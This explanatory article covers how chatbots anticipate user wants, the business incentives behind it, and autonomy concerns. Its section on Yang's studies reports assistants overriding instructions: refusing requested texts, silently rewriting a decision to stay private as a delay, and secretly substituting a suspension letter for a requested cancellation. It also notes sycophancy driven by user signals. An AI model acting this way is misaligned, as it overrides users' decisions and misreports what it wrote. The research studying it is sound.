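# Why companies build chatbots that anticipate what users want, and what this does to user autonomy

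## How a chatbot works out what its user wants

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, began as places to ask questions, and people now also use them to shop, plan trips, sort email and run errands online. Over the past two years their makers have invested heavily in anticipation, in which a chatbot predicts what the user wants and suggests or does it without being asked. Anticipation can save people effort, and people tend to return to products that do so, which is worth money to the company. But the knowledge about a person that makes good guesses possible can also be used to steer them. Much of the argument over these products is therefore about autonomy, meaning a person's ability to form aims they endorse on reflection and to act on them.

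Suppose someone opens a chatbot on a Sunday and types "help me plan dinner this week". The message leaves out how many people will eat, what foods they avoid, how much they can spend and which evenings they are at home. It is also unclear whether "plan" means a menu, a shopping list or a restaurant booking. To give a useful reply, the chatbot has to get these details from somewhere else.

### What training contributes

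A language model is a large neural network that a company has trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, often hundreds of times for one reply. The text includes the user's message, the company's instructions, the earlier part of the conversation and any stored information about the user. The model's predictions depend only on this text and on the numerical weights set during training.

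A model with no further training might continue the dinner request with anything that resembles internet text, such as another person's complaint about cooking. Preference training turns this predictor into an assistant by making it give more of the answers that people choose or rate highly. In the classic method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, that chance is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The company then adjusts the language model toward high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

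Training on raters' choices affects how readily a chatbot guesses. If raters mostly pick a finished seven-day menu over a reply that opens with five questions, training will push the model toward assuming a household size instead of asking for one. Because the raters are not the users, the score reflects what raters on average liked when they read the answer, which may not match what the user's household needs.

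Companies supplement paid raters with user signals, which are data from ordinary use such as thumbs-up clicks and choices between two answers. When OpenAI announced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it said the changes in tone and relevance responded directly to user feedback. It also tested accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, where the rate of false statements fell by 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without. In 2025, OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew.

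Companies also use user signals to make product decisions that involve no training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for late summer 2026 contain two examples. On August 21, the company began ranking plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services, by whether people keep using them after installation. On September 14, it changed the default for newly connected health data so that ChatGPT can use the data when relevant without asking each time, except for sensitive actions. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen this. The company thus used the majority's choice to predict what every new user would want. New users who, like the other 30% or so, would not have chosen this setting now have to find it and change it.

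### Reading the request

The chatbot's first evidence about the user is the wording of the request. In a request about dinner this week, "dinner" without "party" suggests routine meals, and "this week", sent on a Sunday, suggests five to seven of them. Earlier turns add more evidence. If the user asked about cheap school lunches ten minutes ago, they probably have children and a tight budget. The model can use earlier turns without a separate module because they are part of the text it predicts from, and they make some continuations more probable than others.

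Developers now train for this skill explicitly. OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant was better at recognizing the "subtext of questions". In June 2026 it updated the successor model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and described the new version as "better at identifying the underlying goal behind a question", especially when people are planning, deciding or shopping. After the same update, the model also made more use of the user's location, and after another in August it took better account of local time. It may therefore answer the dinner request differently at six on a Wednesday evening than on a Sunday morning.

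Chatbots can also misread subtext. OpenAI conceded that its previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked why they could not find love in San Francisco. The older model opened by assuring the user that they were not broken, though the user had not suggested they were. The newer model dropped the reassurance but later wrote, "You're actually moving to New York soon", which the user had not mentioned in the question. That detail presumably came from stored information about the user, and its usefulness depended on whether they still planned to move.

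### Memory and the user profile

A chatbot's memory stores facts and summaries from past chats for use in later ones. *Dreaming* describes the history of OpenAI's version. The first version, released in April 2024, was a list of saved notes. ChatGPT added to it only during conversations, and mostly on a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that picks out details from a user's chat history without being asked to save them. In June 2026 it rebuilt the whole system around that process, starting with paying users in the United States. A roughly fivefold cut in the computing required then made it practical to begin offering the system to free users.

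In the case of the dinner request, the user might have mentioned being vegetarian in passing some months ago, in a chat about a work trip, and may since have forgotten doing so. The background process would later have condensed that chat and many others into a profile. On Sunday, the software would give the model the relevant part of the profile along with the new message, and the model would suggest a menu without meat.

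OpenAI tests almost exactly this case by checking whether a vegetarian who asks for meal-prep suggestions gets vegetarian ones. Two other tests check whether the model recalls facts, such as which camera a person owns, and whether its answers stay correct as time passes. The company reported gains on these tests, though it designed them itself, for its own product. The tester knows the right answer in these tests because the user has already supplied the relevant fact. The tests therefore measure recall and updating, but give little evidence of how well a model predicts something the user has never mentioned.

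The test of time addresses outdated memories. In OpenAI's example, a user who has returned home to California asks for takeaway that is still open tonight, and the chatbot lists all-night restaurants in Singapore because its memory still places the user there. That error is easy to spot, but a profile that still lists "vegetarian" a month after the user started eating fish is harder to catch because the resulting menu looks reasonable. Users can read a summary of their profile, correct it or delete it. However, OpenAI cautions that deleting memories leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns the memory feature back on.

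A profile can also draw on much more than chats. Woodward (2026) announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini users in the United States could link Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search to the chatbot. The dinner planner's profile could then include grocery receipts, a school timetable and a history of cooking videos. ChatGPT users can connect email, calendars, health records and, in the United States, bank accounts. When OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personal in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the changes could increase both people's reliance on the chatbot and its access to their lives. Reliance and access are connected because each additional source of data improves the chatbot's guesses, and better guesses give people a reason to connect another source.

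### Assistants that start the exchange

Unlike the chatbots in the cases described so far, a proactive assistant starts an exchange or a task without a prompt. OpenAI released an early mass-market example, ChatGPT Pulse, in September 2025 to subscribers of Pro, its most expensive consumer plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the software combined a user's memory, chat history and direct feedback each night, researched what seemed relevant, and presented the results the next day as illustrated cards. One of the company's examples was an idea for a quick, healthy dinner that evening, which in effect answers the Sunday request before the user makes it.

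OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* listed the signals used to choose topics, which included memory, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on the cards, connected apps, and news on subjects related to those the user had already explored. Someone who had asked about an urban garden and was known to love tomatoes might receive research on which variety to plant. Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, gave the rationale in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, writing that Pulse would help people "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask".

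Experience with Pulse suggests that history alone was a weak guide to what users wanted. OpenAI warned that users might see tips for a project they had already finished, and many of the students who tested Pulse early found it useful only once they started telling ChatGPT what they wanted to see. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire Pulse within 14 days and move its functions into scheduled tasks. It said that proactive features had been most useful when they were personalised, led to action and let the user steer them, and that users engaged strongly with tasks. With a scheduled task, the user gives an instruction once, such as to suggest a dinner every afternoon, and the chatbot keeps carrying it out. Free users have been able to run up to three scheduled tasks since late August.

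Scheduled tasks brought ChatGPT closer to relying on explicit requests, but OpenAI soon also built agents that work unprompted. On September 29, 2026, it introduced dots, always-on agents that pursue a user's goals between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out*). A dot can look through connected apps between conversations, but this unprompted work is read-only (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). In late October, dots began texting some American users first, with updates that "may be relevant".

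On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan and to subscribers in Europe, where regulatory approvals had delayed the launch. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had been sceptical of such agents, described setting one up on a whim and then receiving notifications "without having to input anything else". The observations in them impressed her. This is one person's experience, but it suggests how little a user now has to tell the agent.

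Google's nearest counterpart to Pulse is the Daily Brief in Gemini. Google says it draws on the user's Gmail, calendar and past Gemini chats every morning to produce a list of priorities. 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* describes a list that starts with urgent items and ends with long-term goals and "suggested next steps". Google introduced the feature for paying subscribers in May 2026 and made it free in the United States on September 8. Users must first turn on Gemini's memory and give it access to their Google Workspace data, according to Droid Life (2026).

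In July, Meta added a daily briefing and recurring jobs, such as a weekly meal plan, to Meta AI (Meta, 2026). In September it introduced Muse, a personal agent that Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes as "more proactive and long-running than typical chatbots". Meta has also tested chatbots with invented personalities that send follow-up messages about earlier chats, according to Windows Report's *AI might not be your best friend, but Meta is working on making it feel like one*, which draws on leaked documents obtained by Business Insider. The chatbots could follow up only if the user had started a chat and exchanged at least five messages within two weeks, and they stopped if the first follow-up went unanswered. Unlike a meal plan that the user has requested, these messages were meant to keep users engaged, according to the documents.

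Perhaps the most literal form of anticipation is a feature OpenAI released in October 2026 for Codex, its programming tool. After each reply, the software predicts the user's next message and places it in the text box, where the user can accept it with one key, edit it and send it. The feature is on by default for users in the trial.

### Three senses of "want"

Companies promise that all these products will deliver what the user wants, but "want" can mean at least three things. A stated want is what a person says they want. A revealed want is what their behaviour suggests they want. A reflective want is what they would endorse after thinking it over.

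The three kinds of want can differ in the dinner request. Suppose the user's stated want is five healthy, home-cooked meals. In most weeks, however, this user cooks on Monday and Tuesday and by Wednesday is asking which takeaways deliver after eight. The revealed want is for convenience, and a system that went by behaviour would offer a takeaway at half past seven on Wednesday. If the user thought about it, they might decide that they care most about two unhurried evenings at the table with their children, whoever cooks and whatever they eat. Neither the request nor the order history contains that aim, and serving it might mean moving a meeting instead of choosing a recipe.

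Companies learn what users say they want from messages and saved preferences, and what users' behaviour suggests they want from clicks, purchases and repeat use. They have no comparable stream of data on what users would endorse on reflection. Preference training mostly records judgements that people made shortly after reading an answer. A chatbot can ask users what they would endorse on reflection, and a rating given a week later probably comes closer to this than one given on the spot. Still, behaviour is not always the worse guide. People sometimes say they want things that they merely think they ought to want, and on reflection they might defend what they actually did, such as ordering a takeaway on a Wednesday.

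Under the working definition above, autonomy involves both forming aims and acting on them, and anticipation can affect the two differently. A good meal plan helps the user act, but if plans arrive every week before the user has thought about dinner, the user may gradually stop considering what they want from it. An assistant can also interfere with action directly, by doing something other than what the user decided. Whether either case is manipulation depends on how one defines the term, but researchers can measure the second.

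### When history overrides the current request

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), a set of three studies published in October, examines what happens when a user changes direction. It uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without the user's authorisation. For example, a long-time vegetarian might ask for chicken on Friday and get a dinner plan with tofu in it. Lock-in is a counterpart to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A locked-in model gives too much weight to who the user has been, whereas a sycophantic model gives too much weight to what the user is expressing now.

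The first study collected 118 public reports of related behaviour. In one, an assistant refused to write another image prompt, listed the user's earlier attempts that day and called the requests procrastination. In another, an assistant cited a remark about poor sleep when it refused to answer an unrelated technical question. Yang contrasts these cases with that of a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project never to supply complete code, later asked for some anyway, and was delighted when it declined. The programmer had authorised the restriction in advance. Such reports show that the behaviour occurs, but they cannot show how often.

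For the second study, Yang tested six models. Each model first spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove a senior employee, with a program playing the executive. The executive then asked for a text that contradicted the discussion, such as an offer to reinstate the employee after a conversation defending the removal. In another test, a founder discussed worries about taking a company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board.

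| Model | Requested text delivered (of 45) | Delivered texts with unrequested changes | Board email (of 15): faithful / decision altered / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

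When five of the models received the staffing requests with no conversation beforehand, they delivered all 130 texts, so the resistance came from the conversation history. Some of that resistance is defensible. In 38 of the 41 cases where Claude didn't deliver the text, it asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Many people would expect this of a good adviser, and the simulated executive never gave a reason for the change of mind. The altered texts are harder to excuse. In the board test, 36 of 90 emails described a decision to stay private as a pause or a delay. Yang also asked each model in the staffing test for its opinion afterwards, and 268 of 270 replies took a position that drew on the earlier conversation. Even models that had complied could do this, so a model can have a picture of the user without acting on it.

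The third study tested what people do when this happens to them. Yang recruited 360 American adults to manage an imaginary $10,000 investment with an assistant whose replies were all scripted. Participants first wrote a letter supporting the venture. They then learned that its lead investor had pulled out money, chose to withdraw in full and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. In one group, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them. Of the 60 people in that group, 45 sent the suspension letter and seven sent a cancellation, compared with 53 of 60 who cancelled in the group whose assistant did as asked. The first group was no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

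The figure of 45 probably overstates the harm, because 34 of those people later said they wanted suspension, while 11 still wanted to cancel. They were asked only after the letter was sent, so nobody can tell whether the 34 had changed their minds, missed the substitution or came to accept it later. Even with the compliant assistant, 43% ended up favouring suspension, so the decision was unstable even without the substitution. Participants also could not edit the letter themselves, and no real money was at stake. The 11 are the clearest cases of people whose action departed from their stated intention. In the second study, the histories built up within a single long conversation, and Yang has not tested profiles that form over months. ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-6.

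Yang also tested whether asking before intervening would help. One group's assistant offered a choice between hearing its view and going straight ahead. Every letter this group sent was faithful to the instruction, but only 61% of its members sent one, compared with 88% of those who had the compliant assistant. That was about as low as when the assistant openly resisted. Yang therefore recommends asking such questions only when the stakes are high. If an assistant departs materially from a request, Yang says it should disclose the change outside the text it has written and get the user's explicit approval.

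## Why companies gain when a chatbot anticipates wants

A chatbot that anticipates what users want costs more to run than one that only answers requests, because background memory and always-on agents use extra computing power. Companies accept the extra cost largely because they expect anticipation to improve retention, the share of people still using a product weeks or months later.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. OpenAI argues that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe. How a company earns its money determines how much a return visit is worth and whether a long visit is worth more than a short one.

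### What a loyal subscriber is worth

When users pay a flat monthly fee, a company can earn more from each one by keeping them subscribed longer. Suppose a hypothetical company charges $8 a month and spends $3 serving each subscriber. If 10% of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for 1 / 0.10 = 10 months and is worth 10 × $5 = $50. If the company then adds a memory feature, so that people no longer have to explain their diet and budget every Sunday, and the share who leave falls to 8%, the average stay rises to 12.5 months. Each subscriber is then worth $62.50, which is 25% more, without a price increase.

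In general, a subscriber is worth m / c, where m is the monthly profit per subscriber and c is the share of subscribers who leave each month. Because c is in the denominator, cutting it by two percentage points is worth more to a company that already loses few subscribers. With a monthly profit of $5, going from 4% to 2% would double the value of a subscriber from $125 to $250. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave in any month, whereas new subscribers often leave sooner than old ones.

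If 8% of subscribers leave each month, a monthly profit of $4 per subscriber would still make each one worth $50. The company could therefore spend up to $1 more per subscriber each month on the memory and background research needed to anticipate wants without ending up worse off.

### What one more message earns

Retention is easy to confuse with time spent, since people who stay with a product also tend to use it a lot. Looking at what a company earns from one extra message makes the difference clear. Suppose that answering it costs one cent, a figure that is invented, like the others in the table.

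| Source of revenue | Assumption about the extra message | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The monthly fee stays the same | −1 cent |
| Advertising | 2% chance of a click on an ad, at $2.50 a click | +4 cents |
| Sales commission | 0.5% chance of a $100 purchase, with a 4% commission | +1 cent |
| Pay-per-use | The customer pays 3 cents for the message | +2 cents |

With all four sources of revenue, the company gains by keeping a profitable customer, but a flat subscription gives it no direct reason to prolong a conversation. The most profitable subscriber would pay every month and never write, but such people eventually notice the charge and cancel. The company therefore wants subscribers to return often enough to feel the fee is worthwhile, and to get what they need in few messages. Suggesting the right dinner menu the first time helps with both. Longer conversations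 can still be profitable if they are part of the reason people stay. In the example above, the extra $1 a month would cover the cost of 100 more messages.

With advertising, the return depends on the subject of the conversation and on how the ads are priced. A message about a poem may carry no ad and lose the company a cent, while one about accounting software could earn several. In ChatGPT's pilot, advertisers paid each time an ad appeared, but Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* reported in May 2026 that they could pay per click. By the end of August, most campaigns either paid per click or bid for an outcome such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Payment per appearance rewards a company for longer conversations with more room for ads, whereas the newer methods reward something much closer to anticipation, which is predicting what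 a person is ready to act on.

A sales commission is a share of the price when someone buys through the chatbot. Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT, has said that OpenAI was exploring such commissions, according to NE Herald's *OpenAI's Nick Turley on ChatGPT's explosive growth*. A commission gives the company a reason to reach the sale quickly, because ten more messages about running shoes raise its costs but not its commission. It also gives the company a reason to prefer a more expensive pair. At a 4% commission, the company earns $6 on a $150 pair and $4 on a $100 pair, even if the cheaper shoes suit the runner just as well.

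Businesses and software developers commonly pay for the tokens a model reads and writes. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains that when agents take more steps and use more tokens on each task, the customer's bill and the provider's revenue both rise. An agent that starts useful work unprompted can therefore bring in money that a passive one would not. Customers who see an itemised bill have some protection against needless work, which users of a free chatbot lack because they give their attention instead of money.

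### Why a familiar chatbot is hard to leave

Economists use the term "switching cost" for the money, time or effort a customer loses by moving to a rival. Early chatbots had almost no switching costs, since anyone could paste the same question into another website. Memory raises these costs. After a year, the dinner planner's chatbot might know the family's diet and budget, have access to their calendar and carry out several scheduled tasks. A rival with a better model could still give worse answers for the first few weeks.

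Suppose the rival would be worth $2 a month more to this user once it knew them, but explaining everything again would be as unpleasant as losing $20. Switching would be worthwhile only if they expected to use the rival for more than ten months. Otherwise, the first company can offer a slightly worse product or charge slightly more and still keep the customer. A company that looks only at retention can't tell whether people stay because its guesses are good or because starting again is tiresome, and it earns the same fee either way.

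Memory may also be valuable to advertisers. OpenAI was considering using stored details to personalise ads when it extended memory to free users, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian*. Memory makes free users less likely to leave, and personalised ads could also make each visit more profitable.

It is hard to establish how strongly memory keeps people from leaving a chatbot. NE Herald reported that recent groups of ChatGPT subscribers stayed as active as they had been at the start, or became more active, whereas use of many technology products falls over time. Switching may have become harder for them, but a simpler explanation is that the product improved. People with long chat histories are also likely to be those who enjoyed the chatbot most to begin with. After ChatGPT began drawing on users' whole chat histories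 in April 2025, its rival Gemini still grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Some of those people were probably using both chatbots, each of which has a free version.

Besides using memory to improve the service for one person, a company can use usage data to improve it for everyone. When people choose between two answers, rewrite a suggestion or abandon a task halfway, the company learns which of its guesses failed. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to choose between, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. A start-up with 100,000 users can't collect comparisons on that scale, although a company presumably learns less from the millionth comparison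 on a common question than from each of the first thousand.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which computing power produces better models, better models attract more users, and revenue from those users pays for more computing power. This cycle depends more on money than on data, so a well-funded rival can join it at any point. Google did so, and by late 2025 OpenAI's leaders were worried.

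### Growth targets at OpenAI

ChatGPT's growth slowed after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Users complained that the model was a smaller advance than they had expected and was colder than its predecessor, GPT-4o, according to The Information. In October, Turley told staff in a memo that OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year, the technology newsletter Platformer reported. OpenAI had already declared a "code orange", its second-highest level of alarm. Executives thought the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to a New York Times report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*.

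A company can meet a target for daily users without attracting anyone new if people who come twice a week start to come three times. A morning briefing or an unprompted update can give people a reason to open the app on a day when they had nothing to ask. OpenAI could also pursue this target and keep its promise not to judge success by time spent, since a one-minute visit counts as much as a two-hour one.

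In early December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". In a memo, he told staff to pause side projects, such as the Sora video generator, for eight weeks and to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of feedback that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic earlier that year. He also called for more personalisation. According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, ChatGPT's personalisation, speed and reliability all needed work. Turley wrote publicly that the company wanted the chatbot to "feel even more intuitive and personal".

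Gizmodo reported that the memo also delayed OpenAI's work on advertising, its shopping and health agents, and Pulse, a daily digest that was then its most proactive product. OpenAI was willing to postpone a new source of revenue to keep its users, without whom advertising would be worth little. The delay to Pulse suggests that the company expected more from personalising ordinary replies than from sending messages nobody had asked for. Altman had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, and the article that Low reposted warned that OpenAI might be unable to pay for them if it kept losing ground. An OpenAI spokeswoman gave a different reason for seeking popularity, saying that the company planned to distribute the benefits of advanced AI through broad adoption.

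The push seemed to work at first. In February 2026, ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to Business Today (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders told investors that updates which made the model warmer had helped. But the updates also changed the model's abilities, so it's unclear how much warmth contributed to the rebound. Growth then slowed. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users early in the year, and at 10% a month it would have reached a billion within about a month. Palazzolo and Woo reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* that it was still just short of a billion in late July.

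OpenAI hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reported in April that the company had missed that goal and several monthly sales targets. The rate at which subscribers cancelled, which is c in the formula above, also remained a problem. A chatbot that understands well what its users want should lower that rate. OpenAI announced more than a billion weekly users on August 31.

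### The growth of advertising

By then OpenAI had a second way to profit from people who came back. In 2024 Altman had described advertising as a last resort, but the company burned through about $8 billion of cash in 2025 (Olson, *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, 2026), and it began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. It measures the growth of its ad revenue as an annualised run rate, which extends a recent period's revenue over twelve months.

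ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and OpenAI put it at $1 billion on August 31. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, said it was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Battelle (2026) wrote in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that OpenAI hoped to repeat Google's rise.

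These figures make the business look larger than it is. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* cautions that a run rate is not very informative for companies whose revenue fluctuates over the year, and advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday. If the rate rose steadily between the reported dates and then held at $3 billion throughout December, ads would bring in roughly $850 million in 2026, about a third of the $2.5 billion that Axios reported as OpenAI's goal for the year.

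Advertising is also a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely changed in two months and about 20% below what it had expected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. With the rest of the business stalling, a source of revenue that tripled in three months is bound to get attention.

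OpenAI aims to earn $100 billion from ads in 2030, twice its current annualized revenue from all sources. Its ads now bring in $3 billion a year, or less than $3 per weekly user. Even if ChatGPT doubled its audience to two billion, OpenAI would need about $50 a year from each user. To reach its goal, it will have to make each user far more valuable to advertisers. Knowing what a person is about to buy is one of the most direct ways to do that. OpenAI already tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals and explain their constraints, though it promises that ads do not influence the answers.

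### How other companies' incentives differ

Google has long earned most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away a chatbot that keeps people using its other services. Olson wrote in January 2026 that Google was preparing to put ads in the chatbot, Gemini, too. Moving to Gemini is easier for many people than leaving it, because someone who links Gmail and Google Photos gives it years of personal history on the first day, whereas another company's chatbot would have to ask for access or build up its own record.

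In late 2025 Google's Gemini was still well behind ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini and more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. These figures understate the gap, because a monthly count includes people who came only once that month. Website visits in November show it more clearly, with about 1.35 billion for Gemini and 5.84 billion for ChatGPT.

Meta also depends on advertising, which it sells mainly on Facebook and Instagram. A conversation with Meta AI about a camping trip could be valuable to the company even if no ad appeared in the chat, because the conversation reveals an interest that advertisers would pay to target elsewhere. Time spent also matters more to Meta than to a company funded by subscriptions, because its social networks earn more the longer people scroll. The follow-up messages that Meta tested for its chatbot characters fit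 this business model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, depends much more on businesses. They supplied roughly 80% of its revenue, according to Morningstar, and it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Forlini, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, 2026). In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic argued against putting ads in Claude because they would create an incentive to get people to spend more time with it and return more often. It added that the most useful exchange might be a short one.

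The argument about time is sound, but the one about return visits is weaker, because companies that sell subscriptions also gain when people come back. Anthropic sells subscriptions, and it earns more from pay-per-use customers when its agents do more work. Its business customers can at least measure what they get for their money. Morningstar describes this revenue as repeatable but not necessarily under contract, so a customer who finds the agents wasteful may be free to leave.

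OpenAI now earns money from both businesses and consumers. In August, Friar told investors that business customers were bringing in more, although investors who spoke to Forlini thought the consumer side could prove a hidden strength.

Retention and time spent are hardest to separate in companion chatbots, which people use for a lasting relationship with a character rather than for tasks. Apps such as Replika charge a flat subscription fee, so each extra message costs them money. But while a meal planner is finished once the menu is ready, a companion has no such stopping point. Subscribers pay for the conversation itself, so an app that cut it short to save a cent would risk losing the monthly fee. To keep that fee, the app has to predict what will make a person want to talk again tomorrow, which may be comfort, flattery or the worry that the character will miss them. In its research on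 how people turn to Claude for emotional support, Anthropic warned that business incentives could lead AI systems to exploit such feelings for engagement or revenue.

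## The case that anticipation is good service

A company can profit from anticipating what users want and still serve them well. A restaurant profits when a waiter remembers a regular customer's allergy, and the customer benefits too. Chatbot companies and many researchers who build proactive assistants make this case, with some of the reasoning drawn from economists. They argue that people struggle to say what they want, that users can leave a company that exploits them, that commercial revenue pays for free access, and that overruling people's choices is disrespectful.

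### Help for people who don't know what to ask

The person who wanted help with dinner left out the budget and the number of eaters, perhaps because typing everything out is tedious. People also leave out details that they don't realise are important. A tenant who has never heard of a notice period can't ask whether the landlord gave enough notice. A chatbot that answers only the literal question therefore serves experts better than beginners, and it favours people who have time to write careful requests.

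Two small trials lend this some support. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant on augmented-reality glasses that watches someone do a task and offers guidance at each step. Of the 20 people in its user study, 90% found it useful, and agreement was particularly strong among those new to the task. *ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that uses sensors to determine when to help. Several of its 20 participants welcomed suggestions about food because they often struggled to decide what to eat. They found systems that merely asked whether they needed help less useful.

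In both trials, the teams that built the prototypes collected participants' opinions of them. In the ProAgent trial, 90% of participants had never used a proactive assistant, so novelty may have made their opinions more favorable. The people who tried the glasses had an average age of 27 and ranged from undergraduates to PhDs, so they were hardly the least skilled users.

*When May I Help You?* (2026) measured how groups performed when solving puzzles with either a reactive or a proactive robot. Among the 42 participants who had experience with language models, those with the proactive robot took 19% longer on the first puzzle and 56% longer on the second, but 32% less time on the fourth. Only 14 participants lacked such experience, too few to show whether beginners gain more. The only clear difference within that group was that participants found the proactive robot more humanlike.

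### Help at the right moment

Timing may explain some of these mixed results. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional programmers who used a proactive assistant in their normal work for five days. The assistant ran inside a programming tool from JetBrains, which employs two of the researchers. It offered to suggest improvements at three moments, and the programmers could open, dismiss or ignore each offer.

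The programmers opened 52% of the 155 offers that appeared just after they had saved a finished piece of work, and 46% of the 35 that followed a vaguely worded request. They opened only 31% of the 39 offers that appeared just after they had rejected an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62%. One programmer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

The programmers also took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion the assistant volunteered, compared with 101 seconds when they started the chat themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the suggestions fitted what people were already thinking about. But the programmers may have asked about harder problems when they started the chat, or checked the volunteered suggestions less carefully. Two-thirds said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, though only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable. The number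 of machines in use fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier two-week study in which 18 users accepted identical suggestions three times as often when they considered the moment appropriate, such as just after they had expressed frustration. This supports the case for well-timed help, but frustrated people may also be less critical, and a company could time a sales pitch the same way.

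*Proactive Computing* (2026) warns that users may reject even a correct action if it seems unnecessary, intrusive or badly timed, and recommends letting them adjust how much the system does on its own. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) suggests that employees may reject unrequested help because it can threaten their positive sense of themselves. It distinguishes between offering help and providing it without asking, which matters more as assistants gain the ability to act.

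An assistant could avoid some wrong guesses by asking questions first. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. The assistant answered half of them at once and first asked the others two questions about preferences that the brief had left open, such as whether they would install a smart lock themselves. In both groups, two of the three answers broke a requirement stated in the brief, such as a deadline for the installation.

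People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing its answers, asked for fewer changes and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Yet 143 of the 180 participants had said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

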